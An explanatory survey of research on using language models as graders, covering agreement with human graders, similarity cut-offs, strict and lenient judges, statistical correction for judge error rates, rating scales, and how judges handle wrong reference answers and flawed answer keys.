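The expected agreement is how often two graders would agree by chance, given how often they say "correct". Scott's π, one version of this statistic, calculates it from both graders' pooled verdicts and gives a perfect grader a score of 1. If the true labels are 80% "wrong" and a grader rejects everything, the grader matches 80% of the labels, and 90% of the pooled verdicts are "wrong". The expected agreement is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so π is (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18 = −0.11.

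### Small graders that can see the reference

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used Scott's π to compare ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH. Math-Verify supplied the correct verdicts.

| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B), with the reference | 0.98 |
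| DeepSeek-V3 (671B), without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the problems | 0.26 |

Seeing the reference mattered far more than model size. A grader that sees it only has to recognise two forms of the same answer, instead of working out whether the solution is right. The multiple-choice version did badly, and 85% of its errors were false positives. Qwen2.5-7B could often pick the right option for a problem it couldn't solve unaided.

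Math-Verify seems to have been a sound standard here, because if it had often rejected correct answers, graders that could see the reference would have disagreed with it. It was part of the program that rejected many correct MATH answers in the April 2026 study, but it probably worked better here because all the responses came from one model and varied less in format.

A grader can be too small to be reliable. In the April 2026 study, Qwen-3 0.6B agreed with the labels on only 58.7% of MATH answers and 54.0% of ARC-Easy answers before any training. The two studies used different responses and prompts, so they don't show exactly where between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters a model becomes reliable.

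Chandak and colleagues also had people grade answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two multiple-choice sets, with the options removed. They first filtered out questions too vague to have a single answer without the options, like "Which of these is a mammal?" When given the reference answer, recent models, even small ones, agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

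*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) found similar agreement between human graders and a larger commercial model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. The model graded short answers to mathematics, factual and reading questions against references, and two people independently graded 400 of those answers. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Scott's π does but keeps the two graders' proportions of each grade separate.

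| Graders compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and annotator 1 | 98.8% | 0.97 |
| Gemini and annotator 2 | 96.2% | 0.93 |
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 97.5% | 0.95 |

The sample contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would have had a kappa of 0. Half the answers came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini-2.5-Flash itself. Gemini agreed with people equally often on both halves (0.95), so it showed no sign of favouring its own answers.

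### Similarity cut-offs as tests of correctness

Many researchers still decide whether an answer is correct by applying a cut-off to a similarity score. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on predicting when a language model's output is wrong. About 39% used an LLM judge, 28% used word overlap and 16% used semantic similarity, and some used several methods. Of the 61 papers that judged correctness automatically, only 14 checked those judgments against human ones.

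The cut-offs in these papers vary widely. Some accept an answer if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.5, and others require 0.7. Two papers used a DistilRoBERTa encoder, but one set the cosine cut-off at 0.5 and the other at 0.7, so differences between encoders can't explain all the variation.

Ilia and Aziz also compared such criteria with human verdicts on short factual answers to TriviaQA and AmbigQA questions from four models of up to 8 billion parameters. When a question had several references, they used the highest score from each similarity metric. They rated each criterion by its own F1, which here combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that are accepted).

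Exact match and BLEU with a cut-off of 0.6 did badly on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. ROUGE-L was mediocre with a cut-off of 0.3, but with a cut-off of 0.1 it was among the best criteria, along with the LLM judges GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The low cut-off probably works because it accepts correct answers written as full sentences, while wrong answers to trivia questions often share no words with the reference. The ranking changed with the model and the questions, but LLM judges generally had high F1, as did semantic similarity at one cut-off or another. Finding the right cut-off requires human labels, which most of the surveyed papers didn't collect.

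A high cut-off for cosine similarity or BERTScore can cause correct answers to be marked wrong because they include an explanation or use different words. Lowering the cut-off can let through wrong answers of the right type, such as a different year or city. Raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, which leaves little room for a cut-off that avoids both errors.

LLM judges have no similarity cut-off to tune, and they make other kinds of mistakes. In the April 2026 study, 22% of the disagreements between Nemotron and people arose because Nemotron misjudged wordy answers with several valid steps or partial answers. Another 9% involved fine distinctions in meaning. Ilia and Aziz found that when Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers, the wrong ones it accepted tended to be ones it had originally given a high probability. It may have given more weight to its original answers than to the references,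 although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

F1 doesn't show whether a criterion rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones. Suppose 100 of a model's 200 answers are right, so its true accuracy is 50%. A strict criterion accepts 80 right answers and no wrong ones, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8. A lenient criterion accepts all 100 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1. Both have an F1 of 0.89, but the model's measured accuracy is 40% under the strict criterion and 62.5% under the lenient one.

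Such errors can also reverse a comparison between methods. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven methods for predicting which answers are wrong, first by human verdicts and then by each automatic criterion. One method, predictive entropy, has the model answer the same question ten times and treats variation as a sign of error. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, it ranked last under the human verdicts but had an average rank of 1.3 under criteria with an F1 below 0.3.

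Predictive entropy and exact match may agree because both depend on wording. Predictive entropy counts two differently worded answers as different even if they mean the same thing, so it is lowest when the model repeats a short answer word for word. Exact match accepts mainly short answers in a standard form. If that is the reason, their agreement is weak evidence about correctness.

The researchers labelled only 100 answers for each combination of model and question type and found this enough to tell good criteria from bad ones. Evaluators could therefore check a cut-off or a judge on their own data with a similarly small set of labels.

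### Questions with one correct answer

The high agreement in these studies applies to questions with one correct short answer, where the grader mainly has to recognise that answer in different words. Agreement falls when the question is ambiguous, even if it is short and factual. Two people who graded Llama-3.1-8B's answers for Ilia and Aziz had a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on the ambiguous questions from AmbigQA.

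Comparing an answer with a single reference can also fail when a task has many correct answers. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for any graph, or network, containing a cycle, which is a path that returns to its starting point. A grader that requires a match with the reference would reject most correct graphs, whereas checking directly for a cycle is easy and needs no reference. Longer answers are also harder to score because they can include only some of the required points, and the grader then has to decide how much each omission matters.

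## Examination answers graded by judges stricter or more lenient than people

On questions with one short correct answer, LLM judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with one another. Longer answers leave more room for disagreement, because an answer can be correct but incomplete, and graders differ in how heavily they penalize omissions. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement on questions about fire-safety law that the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, using the agency's official replies as references. GPT-4o both answered the questions and judged the answers, and two of the researchers also graded them.

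| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the human graders agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In nearly all the other cases, the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted, so accuracy was 62.1% by the judge's grades and 72.0% by the humans' grades.

The judge's instructions were to accept an answer if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply. Two graders can agree on the facts but disagree about what is sufficient. Chae and colleagues report that the judge might reject an answer that agreed with the official reply but was less specific. They give a second, seemingly opposite cause in their appendix. Many official replies were terse, and the judge penalised answers that added detail.

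Their example fits both descriptions. Someone asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp might fall under an exemption for places with outside airflow, such as barns, and advised consulting the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt places, including that one, without saying which applied to the ramp. The human graders marked this answer correct, but the LLM judge marked it wrong. The judge's verdict is defensible if the person asking wanted a decision about the ramp.

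The human graders also had the relevant legal documents, so they could check details that weren't in the official reply. The LLM judge's prompt contained only the question, the official reply and the candidate answer, so the judge had little basis for telling a correct addition from an invented one.

Similarity scores would have been a poor replacement for this judge. When the models had the relevant legal text, ROUGE-L was 39.0 for Qwen3-8B and 26.5 for GPT-4o, but the judge accepted 18% of Qwen's answers and 59% of GPT-4o's. The researchers checked only GPT-4o's answers by hand, so Qwen's true accuracy is uncertain, but strict grading alone is unlikely to explain why the judge accepted so many more of GPT-4o's answers when Qwen had the higher ROUGE-L score.

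### A gap that varied between models

Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, also found that an LLM judge marked more strictly than a person. They gave 23 models a mock version of the CFA Level III examination, the last of three for investment professionals. GPT-4.1 and a certified human grader both marked all 989 essay answers. The human's marks averaged 68.4 out of 100 and GPT-4.1's averaged 62.8, although the two gave identical marks on about 70% of the answers.

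The researchers suggest two causes for the gap. The prompt told the judge to be strict and to give no points for answers that were "close enough". The answer key was also more concise than most of the models' answers. They tested neither explanation. Only one person graded the answers, so some of the gap may reflect that person's generosity.

The gap also varied widely from model to model, as these five examples show.

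| Model | Human grader | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human minus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 75.2 | +8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 81.9 | 76.5 | +5.4 |
| o4-mini | 79.9 | 83.2 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.5 | 54.4 | +14.1 |
| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 61.1 | +3.3 |

The human ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and o4-mini third, while the judge ranked o4-mini first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth. Adding 5.6 points to every judge score would correct the overall average but still leave o4-mini in first place. The judge was GPT-4.1, and its scores fell furthest below the human's on its own answers.

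Cosine similarity to the answer key was no more reliable. Among the leading models, o4-mini scored lowest at 0.49, while the others scored 0.52 to 0.58.

### Judges that were too lenient

Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEX v2*, graded answers to open-ended questions from the entrance examinations of two Brazilian universities. Their judge, Sabiá-4, split each official answer into criteria and then decided which ones the candidate met. In their example, the question is what the molecule ATP does in muscle contraction. The three criteria are that ATP supplies energy, that it lets two linked proteins separate, and that the proteins are actin and myosin. A candidate that omits the second point gets 2/3 of the marks, or 6.67 out of 10.

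Two people checked 200 of these decisions. They agreed with each other 94.5% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 89.5% of the time and with the other 87.0%. Its most common error was to count a criterion as met when the people did not. Extra detail can't lower a score under this scheme, which may partly explain why this judge was lenient and the one in the law study was strict.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps students postpone examinations. On a scale from 0 to 2, three people gave its answers to 43 questions an average of 1.240 for correctness, while GPT-5.4 gave them 1.442. Out of 100, those averages are 62 and 72. The law study's figures were almost the same, but there the people gave the higher scores. A judge can be lenient about one quality and not another, since the same graders gave nearly equal average ratings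 (1.632 and 1.667) for whether the answers stuck to the university's policy documents.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and its error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes the method from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

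Let θ be the share of answers that are really correct. The judge's sensitivity s is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its false-positive rate f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share q that it accepts overall is then

q = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ

and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the law study, people marked 72.0% of the answers correct and the judge accepted 61.2 of those 72.0 points, so s = 61.2/72.0 = 0.85. It also accepted 0.9 of the 28.0 points that people marked incorrect, so f = 0.9/28.0 = 0.032. If this judge accepts 50% of another system's answers, the estimate is

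θ = (0.50 − 0.032) / (0.85 − 0.032) = 0.57

If 572 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts about 486 of the correct ones and 14 of the 428 wrong ones, for a total of 500.

The formula also shows that a judge with constant error rates can be strict with one system and lenient with another. With the law study's rates, a system that is right 90% of the time scores 77%, and one that is right 10% of the time scores 11%. The two kinds of error cancel when a system's accuracy is about 18%. No system could score above 85% with these rates, so they wouldn't apply to a judge that gave a score of 90%, which the formula would correct to an impossible 106%.

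The measured gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by s − f. This factor is 0.82 both for a strict judge with s = 0.85 and f = 0.03 and for a lenient one with s = 0.97 and f = 0.15. The formula therefore doesn't support the view of Santos and colleagues that leniency is preferable to strictness in a benchmark meant for ranking models.

### When the errors differ between systems

The correction assumes that s and f are the same for every system. Suppose two systems are both right 60% of the time and f is 0.03 for both, but the judge accepts 85% of system A's correct answers and only 75% of system B's, perhaps because B writes more tersely. The judge then reports 52.2% for A and 46.2% for B. Correcting both with A's rates gives 60.0% for A and 52.7% for B. The false gap grows from 6 points to more than 7 because dividing by s − f, which restores true differences to their full size,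 also enlarges false ones.

A poor judge does much more damage. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large as the judge. The value of s − f was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
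| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong conclusion more extreme, and the separate corrections were too imprecise to be useful. PPI++ starts from a model's accuracy on a human-labelled sample, then adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the other answers and on the sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. Here, PPI++ identified the winner correctly but overstated its lead.

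A judge's error rates can also change when developers update the system it grades. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared successive versions of coding agents, using software tests to determine which solutions worked. The judges saw no reference solution. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of the increase may come from sampling noise in the old rates, which the correction magnifies. But the judges did accept a larger share of the failed solutions from stronger agents. Even a judge that treats all agents alike can have lower sensitivity for a new version if that version solves problems whose solutions are harder to recognise.

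The student chatbot shows a similar effect on a smaller scale. The version that Farinas and colleagues deployed ran a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 3B. When the uncompressed model ran on a different server, the human rating for correctness rose from 1.240 to 1.434. The rating from the GPT-5.4 judge rose from 1.442 to 1.481 (an average over three runs), about a fifth as much.

### Human labels for the error rates

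Nobody can work out s and f from the judge's verdicts alone, because many combinations of θ, s and f produce the same q. To estimate them, evaluators need a sample of answers graded by both people and the judge, and the answers should come from the system they want to score.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that overall agreement with people cannot replace the two separate rates, s and f. If most answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything will usually agree with people, but its s and f are both 1, so the formula divides by zero. The sample also has to contain enough wrong answers to estimate f. If a system is right 95% of the time, 100 labels would include only about five wrong answers.

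Correcting a judge's scores with a small labelled sample leaves a wide margin of error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from peer reviews made similar points. On 164 pairs with human labels, it accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs and 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so s was 0.871 and f was 0.032. With only 70 similar pairs, the true s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.95, so an observed rate of 50% would correct to anything between 51% and 62%, before allowing for the uncertainty in f.

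Having the judge grade more pairs wouldn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample. The study applied its correction to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by two human reviewers. The labelled sample contained no pairs of that kind, and the study acknowledges that it didn't test whether the error rates carry over to them.

### The rating scale

Many judges give ratings instead of verdicts, and the scale affects how closely they match people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models rate 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. All three scales allowed fractions, so 3.5 out of 5 could express the same judgment as 70 out of 100.

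| Scale | Agreement between people and judges (ICC) | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one grader is consistently harsher. If people rate three answers 1, 3 and 5 and a judge rates them 0, 2 and 4, the correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.89. The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If people rate them 2, 3 and 4 and the judge rates them 1, 2 and 3, the judge is still one point harsher, but the ICC drops to 0.67. On the 0–5 scale, the average difference was about 10% for ratings of both summaries and the similarity of two sentences, but the ICC was 0.58 for the summaries and 0.91 for the sentences.

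The 0–5 scale had the highest ICC on four of the six benchmarks, but its advantage is small. Sentence similarity, the task closest to comparing a candidate with a reference, had its highest ICC (0.93) on the 0–100 scale.

The human raters may partly explain the weak result for the 0–10 scale. The six men agreed less with one another on that scale (0.84, against 0.90 on the other two), while the language models agreed with one another slightly more on it than on the others. With so few raters, that difference could be due to chance.

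Converting ratings from one scale to another doesn't make them interchangeable. Li and colleagues rescaled each judge's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and compared them across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, was 0.95 for detecting toxic text but only 0.74 for rating open-ended answers. On such answers, a judge's average of 4 out of 5 may not correspond to 80 out of 100 from the same judge.

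### Comparing two judges' averages

Suppose the judge from the law study accepts 62% of system A's answers, and a more lenient judge, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.25, accepts 68% of system B's. Correcting for each judge's errors puts A's accuracy at 72% and B's at 61%, which reverses the order of the raw acceptance rates. The comparison is sound only if each judge's error rates come from human labels on the system it graded, both sets of labels follow the same standard, and the questions are the same or equally hard. The gap must also be larger than the combined uncertainty of the two corrections.

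For ratings, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a Rasch model, which estimates a grader's severity separately from the quality of the text:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for c + 1

Here P(c) is the probability of giving the rating c. If one judge is as likely to give a 4 as a 3, a judge one unit more severe is 2.7 times as likely to give a 3 as a 4. Estimating severity this way requires the judges to rate some of the same texts. Otherwise, a low average could come from either a severe judge or weak answers.

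LLM judges can differ greatly in severity even if their scores correlate about equally well with human scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 Brazilian school essays from a rubric, without reference answers. Their correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Updating a judge to a newer version shifted its scores by up to 133 points, so an apparent decline in students' writing could come from a software update.

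Recent judges still differ in severity. Farinas and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B rate the same seven chatbots from 0 to 2. The three judges ranked the chatbots similarly, but the gap between the best and worst was 0.66 points with GPT-5.4 and about 1.0 with the other two. Gemini rated the weakest chatbot lower than GPT-5.4 did and the other six higher, so adding a constant to one judge's ratings wouldn't make them match the other's.

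Sunkavalli recommends having each judge grade a fixed set of human-scored essays, then using the results to convert its scores to the human scale. Between 30 and 100 essays removed most of the error that this method can correct, and repeating the check after each update would catch most changes in severity. In one test, the conversion reduced a false decline of 133 points to 0.1. The conversion makes group averages comparable, but the judges' scores for individual essays still differ. Having the same judge grade an essay several times makes its score more stable, but doesn't bring it closer to the human one.

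## Judges given a wrong reference answer

The judges described so far worked from references that were presumably correct, but some references are wrong. A judge model may have knowledge from training that contradicts a wrong reference. It can then grade by the reference, as its prompt asks, or by its own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones to test which the judges followed.

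### The swapped-reference experiment

The questions came from four sets. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (facts about people, places and works) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, where some answers change over time. Each question had its true reference and a false replacement. GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence candidate to match each of them, which gave four pairings with known correct verdicts:

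| Reference | Candidate | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Correct |
| True | False | Incorrect |
| False | True | Incorrect |
| False | False | Correct |

The odd-looking results in the last two rows follow from the prompt, which defined a correct answer as one that contains the important information in the reference and doesn't contradict it.

The researchers chose replacements in two ways. Random replacements were answers to other questions in the same set, matched to the original answer by type of name or number. For the best goalkeeper of the 2006 football World Cup, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. For plausible replacements, GPT-5 generated mistakes a person might make, such as Jens Lehmann, and the researchers kept only those that none of the judges considered true.

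Thirteen models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families acted as judges. The table shows how often five of them gave the correct verdict on SciQ.

| Judge | Random: true reference | Random: false reference | Plausible: true reference | Plausible: false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
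| Qwen-3-30B, thinking mode | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Suppose that, when the reference is false, a judge accepts a share x of the candidates that match it and a share y of those that contradict it. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = (x + 1 − y) / 2

A judge that accepts every answer scores 50%, as does one that rejects every answer. A judge that follows only its own knowledge scores 0%, because it rejects the answer that matches the wrong reference and accepts the one that contradicts it. Accuracy falls below 50% only when a judge accepts contradicting answers more often than matching ones, so Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 36.2%, must have done this.

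GPT-4o's 49.8% could come from rejecting everything, accepting everything or guessing. The paper's breakdown by pairing, converted here into acceptance rates for random replacements on SciQ, shows which explanation is correct.

| Judge | Accepts the false answer that matches the reference | Accepts the true answer that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Following the reference perfectly | 100% | 0% |
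| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking mode | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

When given a false reference, GPT-4o rejected nearly everything. It accepted 14.5% of the true answers, compared with 96.3% when given the true reference. This doesn't fit Lee and colleagues' description of judges as disregarding the reference. GPT-4o seems to have accepted an answer only if both the reference and its own knowledge supported it, while Qwen-3-4B in thinking mode usually accepted an answer if either did. Only Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B tended to favour their own knowledge. A wrong reference can therefore make a score too low with one judge and too high with another.

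### Evidence that the judge's knowledge is the cause

Lee and colleagues ran several tests of whether the judges' own knowledge causes these errors. In one, they took questions that a judge had answered differently from the true reference and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", which replaced the original reference, "separationism". On NQ-Open, the judges were about as accurate with the new reference as with the original, so they can compare an answer with a reference.

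This result supports the explanation less than it seems to. On these questions, the *original* reference conflicts with the judge's own answer, so a judge that relied on its own answer should have done noticeably better with the new reference. A gap near zero suggests that the judges followed whichever reference they were given, perhaps because they had little confidence in their own wrong answers.

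Tests of the strength of the belief are more convincing. One test replaced people's names with very famous or obscure ones, chosen by Wikipedia page views. In the goalkeeper question, Buffon became Elizabeth II or Izumi Iimura. Every judge lost more accuracy with the famous names, presumably because it had more knowledge that ruled them out. On FreshQA, judges lost little accuracy on questions whose answers change quickly and more on questions whose answers are permanent. This is reassuring for anyone whose references are newer than the judge's training data.

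SciQ produced the largest losses for most judges. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the fact that scientific knowledge is stable and models learn it firmly. The way they chose random replacements may also contribute. Their categories cover names, dates and quantities, but many science answers are common nouns such as "volcanoes", so the random replacement may not have been the same type of thing as the correct answer.

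### Prompts, model size and reasoning

The researchers also tried to fix the problem in GPT-4o by changing the prompt. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on SciQ when the reference was false.

| Prompt | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with false references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
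| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several such reasonings | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Even an explicit warning that the reference might differ from the model's own knowledge recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning increased the loss on random replacements. A loss of 66.2 points leaves an accuracy of at most 33.8%, so GPT-4o went from rejecting nearly every answer to favouring answers that contradicted the reference. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and GPT-4o explicitly overruled the reference in all of them. In one case, the false reference gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and GPT-4o's reasoning gave Shere Khan as the right answer.

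Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't help and that the problem is a fundamental limitation of current judges. Among the judges without a thinking mode, larger model size indeed didn't help. On SciQ with random replacements, the loss grew from 42 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 to 58 points for the 72-billion-parameter version.

The reasoning models contradict the broader claim. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points in its ordinary version and 13.8 in its thinking version, which is the same size. GPT-5 lost 2.3. Size mattered among the thinking models too, since the 4-billion-parameter one lost 40.0 points. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't fix the problem, so the improvement probably comes from how developers trained the newer models, not just from the extra text before the verdict. The failure looks serious for the judges used in many published results in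 2024 and 2025, but it was largely gone in GPT-5 by August 2025.

### Newer judges that follow a false solution

Judges are right to follow the reference in this experiment, because the prompt defines correctness as matching it, but following a wrong reference is an error when the standard is whether the answer is true. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, used that standard for GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. They took the majority mark of three people as the correct mark. Five newer models marked each answer twice, once with no solution and once with a false one, made by changes such as flipping a sign or multiplying the result by ten. The table gives the average difference from the human mark, as a share of the marks available.

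| Judge | No solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.384 |

All five models marked more accurately with no solution than with a false one. On the 652 questions where people gave full marks, answers lost an average of 29% to 60% of the marks when the judge was given a false solution, depending on the judge. However, the judges didn't follow the false solution completely. The average human mark was 61.6%, so a judge that gave every answer zero would have an error of 0.616, far above any in the table.

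In deferring to the false solution, the judges were mostly following their prompt, which told them to compare each answer with the solution and mark strictly, though it also allowed credit for a clearly correct alternative method. Yeadon and colleagues treat this deference as a vulnerability. The false solution affected the ranking of answers less than the marks themselves. The rank correlation between Claude's marks and people's was 0.820 with no solution and 0.719 with the false one.

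In an earlier study, *No Free Labels* (2025), five judges rejected many correct answers when given correct references that people had edited to make the final answer wrong. These references were mostly on business and finance. References taken from unrelated questions didn't have this effect. GPT-4o sometimes overruled an edited reference. When one swapped the definitions of annuities and IRAs (American retirement accounts), GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct answer, although it had been told in its prompt that the reference was always right.

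These results fit with those of Lee and colleagues. Judges tend to follow a reference that could be right and discount one that makes no sense. Errors in real answer keys are mostly plausible, since somebody once believed them, so the results with plausible replacements are the better guide to practice. When SciQ's reference answers were replaced with plausible false ones, GPT-5 rejected the true answer 96.4% of the time and accepted the false one 99.8% of the time, so nearly every such error in an answer key would lead to wrong scores.

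### How often answer keys are wrong

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, has had the most scrutiny. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers in light of published research. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI, which helped build the exam, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had a wrong or physically impossible reference answer.

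Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts review the whole exam. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and couldn't settle 689. Some corrections changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers. One wrong answer concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The key had "less than 1" because different computing routines on a graphics chip can give slightly different numbers, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

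The exam's question selection probably raised the error rate. Its makers kept questions that leading models had failed, and a model that answers correctly will "fail" any question with a wrong key. Suppose 3% of submitted questions have wrong keys and models fail 20% of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 submissions, the filter keeps the 30 with wrong keys and 194 sound ones, so about 13% of the finished exam has wrong keys.

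Rates of wrong reference answers vary widely elsewhere. GPT-4 wrote the references for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, and *No Free Labels* found that 15 of 40 were wrong or inconsistent. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that wrong keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a set of school exam questions, to about 96%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on statistics exams, found that two of the 25 multiple-choice keys in a high-school exam were wrong. The researchers found no errors in two other exams with a total of 48 multiple-choice questions, but they had reviewed only questions where at most one model's answer matched the key.

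### Should a judge overrule the key?

With error rates like HLE's, a judge that overrules the key could be closer to the truth. Whether it is depends on who is usually right when the two disagree. If the key is wrong on a share e of questions, the judge knows the right answer to a share a, and their errors are independent, then among the disagreements where one of them is right, the key is at fault in a share

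e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If 5% of keys are wrong and a judge knows 90% of the answers, the judge is right in 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095) = 32% of the cases where exactly one of them is right, so overruling the key in those cases would be a mistake about two times out of three. If the judge knows 99% of the answers, the figure rises to 84%. The judge and the key are equally accurate when a = 1 − e, where a is the judge's accuracy and e is the share of wrong keys, and at that point overruling the key is right half the time.

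*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, suggests that models in 2026 were often below that point. It checked about 1,000 questions on which at least half the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong on 23.8% of them and right on 65.4%. A judge that sided with the models' majority answer would have been wrong almost three times as often as right.

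A judge's own knowledge is least useful on hard questions. In one test in *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o chose the better of two answers, using its own answer as the reference. Its agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.14 on questions it couldn't. Judges without a reference also tend to be lenient. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Before You Judge* that eleven models overstated the share of answers that were correct by 11 to 22 percentage points.

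Judges may seldom overrule ordinary references. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a check of 30 verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash found one error, where the judge ignored the reference. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" and the candidate replied that the two characters have no names. That is a reasonable answer, but the reference was about the actors in the 2003 film.

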